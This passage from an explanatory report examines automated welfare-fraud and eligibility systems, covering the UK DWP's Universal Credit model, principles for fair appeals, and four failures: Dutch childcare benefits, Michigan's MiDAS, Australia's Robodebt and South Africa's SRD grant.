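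According to the fairness analysis, the model helped cut this type of fraud by more than half. The model saved less than £1.7 million a year, so other controls probably accounted for most of the reduction, unless the model deterred many fraudsters. Schofield also wrote that the department has no formal random programme for measuring fraud in advances, and put the total for 2024–25 at between nothing and £60 million. The random sample that produced the figure of 2.9 could presumably narrow that range.

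In October 2026, the MP Ben Spencer asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation each year since 2023, how many of those referrals staff had upheld, and what the rates were for each protected group. Lilian Greenwood, answering for the department, gave none of these numbers and said it does not use such models to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation" (Spencer and Greenwood, 2026, *Social Security Benefits*). This may be literally true, since the advances model sends requests to staff for review, but it avoids the question.

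Four weeks later, IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported that the department was testing a model to choose existing claims for Targeted Case Reviews, with staff making every decision. These reviews check whether people are getting the right amount, and can uncover fraud (Welfare Benefits Unit, *Targeted Case Review*). Greenwood's answer, as worded, would not cover a model that selects claims for these reviews either. A mistake could matter more here than with an advance, because people under review already depend on the payments.

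None of these documents gives the number of referrals, so outsiders can't calculate what share were mistaken. The cost of building and running the advances model is also undisclosed, according to Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?* *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk*, by the campaign group Big Brother Watch, reports that the department went to court to keep details of the model's data risks secret.

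The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), a watchdog that protects the rights of EU citizens in Britain, was more satisfied and closed an inquiry in August 2026. *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026), its report, relies partly on classified information that nationality is not a risk factor in the model. But proxies for nationality can have the same effect, and the DWP's own figures show that the model refers non-UK nationals more often. The IMA may have seen evidence that answers this point, but the public can't check.

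### How an appeal should work

Monitoring reveals patterns across many decisions, while an appeal can correct one person's result. Many people have a legal right to appeal, but whether an appeal helps them depends on the details of the process.

If an agency tells a former claimant to repay €3,000, its letter should give the period, the calculation and the records behind it. The agency should send the letter by post as well as to the person's online account, which they may no longer use. It should not collect the money until the appeal is over. An official who had no part in the decision should hear the appeal, look at the original payslips and accept new evidence, because only rerunning the automated check will give the same answer.

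The agency should also have to prove the debt. If it can demand that people disprove a debt from seven years ago, those whose employers have since closed will lose even when they owe nothing. When someone wins an appeal, the agency should refund the money, correct that person's label in its training data, and search for everyone else affected by the same fault.

A low number of appeals does not show that decisions are accurate, although organisations sometimes cite it as evidence. Suppose an agency sends 10,000 repayment demands, of which 3,000 are wrong. If 5% of the people who received wrong demands appeal and 1% of the others do, the agency receives 220 appeals. If it upholds 80% of the 150 valid appeals and 10% of the other 70, it overturns 127 demands. The agency could then accurately report that appeals overturned only 1.3% of its demands, although 30% were wrong.

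Comparing appeals between groups can mislead in the same way. If 10% of wronged people appeal in one group and 2% in another, equal numbers of errors will produce five times as many valid appeals from the first group. To estimate how many demands were wrong, reviewers need to check a random sample of them, including uncontested ones.

### Four failures and their repair

| | Netherlands: childcare benefits | Michigan: unemployment benefits | Australia: Robodebt | South Africa: relief grant |
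|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Method** | A learned model chose some of the cases; officials applied harsh recovery rules | Fixed rules | Fixed rules | Fixed rules |
| **Affected** | More than 40,000 parents recognised as victims | About 44,000 false findings of fraud | About 433,000 people with unlawful debts | Recipients fell from 16 million to 5.6 million |
| **How it surfaced** | Parents, a lawyer, the ombudsman and journalists | Lawsuits, then a state review | Complaints, then test cases | A lawsuit by campaigners |
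| **Time taken** | About five years, from 2014 to 2019 | Nearly two years to stop, over three to admit the scale | Over four years | Nearly three years to a first ruling |
| **Repaid** | At least €30,000 per recognised parent | About $21 million in refunds and a $20 million settlement | About A$750 million in refunds, plus settlements | Nothing yet; the appeal is undecided |

Michigan's system, MiDAS, began in October 2013. It compared claims with employers' records and sent claimants a questionnaire when the two didn't match. Many questionnaires went to online accounts that people had stopped using, and the system treated a failure to reply as fraud. The penalty was up to four times the disputed benefit, and the state could take it from wages and tax refunds. People who never saw the accusation were unlikely to appeal in time. The state later concluded that 85% of 40,195 fully automated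 fraud findings were wrong, as were 44% of 22,589 in which staff were involved. Staff involvement may have prevented many errors, but staff may also have handled different kinds of cases.

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which started in 2015, took a person's annual income from tax records and divided it evenly across the year's fortnights. Someone who earned A$26,000 in six months of work, then claimed benefits for six months with no earnings, appeared to have earned A$1,000 in every fortnight on benefits. The government demanded repayment unless the person could prove otherwise. In 2017, Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard benefit appeals, ruled that averaged income could not by itself prove a debt. The government neither appealed nor changed the scheme, and the tribunal did not publish such rulings. The scheme continued until the government conceded a test case in November 2019.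 The government agreed to pay A$112 million in compensation in a first settlement and a further A$475 million in 2025.

Dutch parents could appeal to the courts when the tax authority demanded back a whole year's childcare benefit over a small mistake, such as a missing receipt, but for years they lost. Until October 2019, the country's highest administrative court held that the law required full repayment. A learned model helped choose which applications officials checked, and for some time one of its inputs was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The Dutch data protection authority found this discriminatory in 2020. According to Amnesty International, officials received no explanation of why the model had given an application a high score. But other families came under suspicion because of the childminding agency they used, and debts reached tens of thousands of euros because of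 the full repayment rule. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

South Africa's relief grant pays R370 (about $23) a month to people with almost no income. Under regulations from April 2022, applications were online-only and relied on automated checks of bank accounts and government databases. Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) explains that the bank check could count any deposit as income, even a loan or money received for someone else. The fall in recipients can't all be due to these checks, because the 2022 regulations also lowered the income limit. Still, the 5.6 million recipients were far fewer than the roughly 18.3 million people the government had estimated to be in need.

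According to *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (Roberts, 2026), the campaigners who sued told the appeal court that the databases wrongly excluded 33% of people and that the state rejected 99% of appeals. If both figures are right and a third of the people who appealed were eligible, appeals corrected at most 3% of the wrongful exclusions in that group. The appeal process was online-only, so it was least accessible to people without a phone.

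The High Court found several of the regulations unconstitutional in January 2025. Roberts (2026) reports in *SRD grant system design has ‘ulterior purpose’ to exclude people* that the judge, Leonard Twala, also found that the system's design had an "ulterior purpose" of excluding people. If so, better software would not have solved the problem. The government's main objection on appeal was cost. According to Damons (2026) in *Judges Grill Treasury On SRD Grant*, the Treasury warned that expanding the grant as ordered could cost up to R139 billion a year. The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026 and had still not ruled three months later, Damons (2026) reports in *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant*.

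The errors in these four systems continued because the agencies treated a mismatch in their records as proof, and people had no effective way to challenge the result. Complexity was not the cause, since three of the systems used only fixed rules and Robodebt's averaging could be explained to anyone in one sentence. Even in the Netherlands, a readable model might have exposed the use of citizenship sooner, but it would have left the recovery rule in place.

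But these four cases were all discovered, so they can't show that learned models are less dangerous. A fixed rule makes the same mistake about everyone, so one claimant's lawyer can identify the mistake and one court can strike down the rule. If a learned model wrongly flags 5% of one group and 2% of another, each person wrongly flagged sees what looks like an isolated mistake. Appeals alone are unlikely to reveal that pattern, so agencies that use learned models need the random sample even more than those that use fixed rules.
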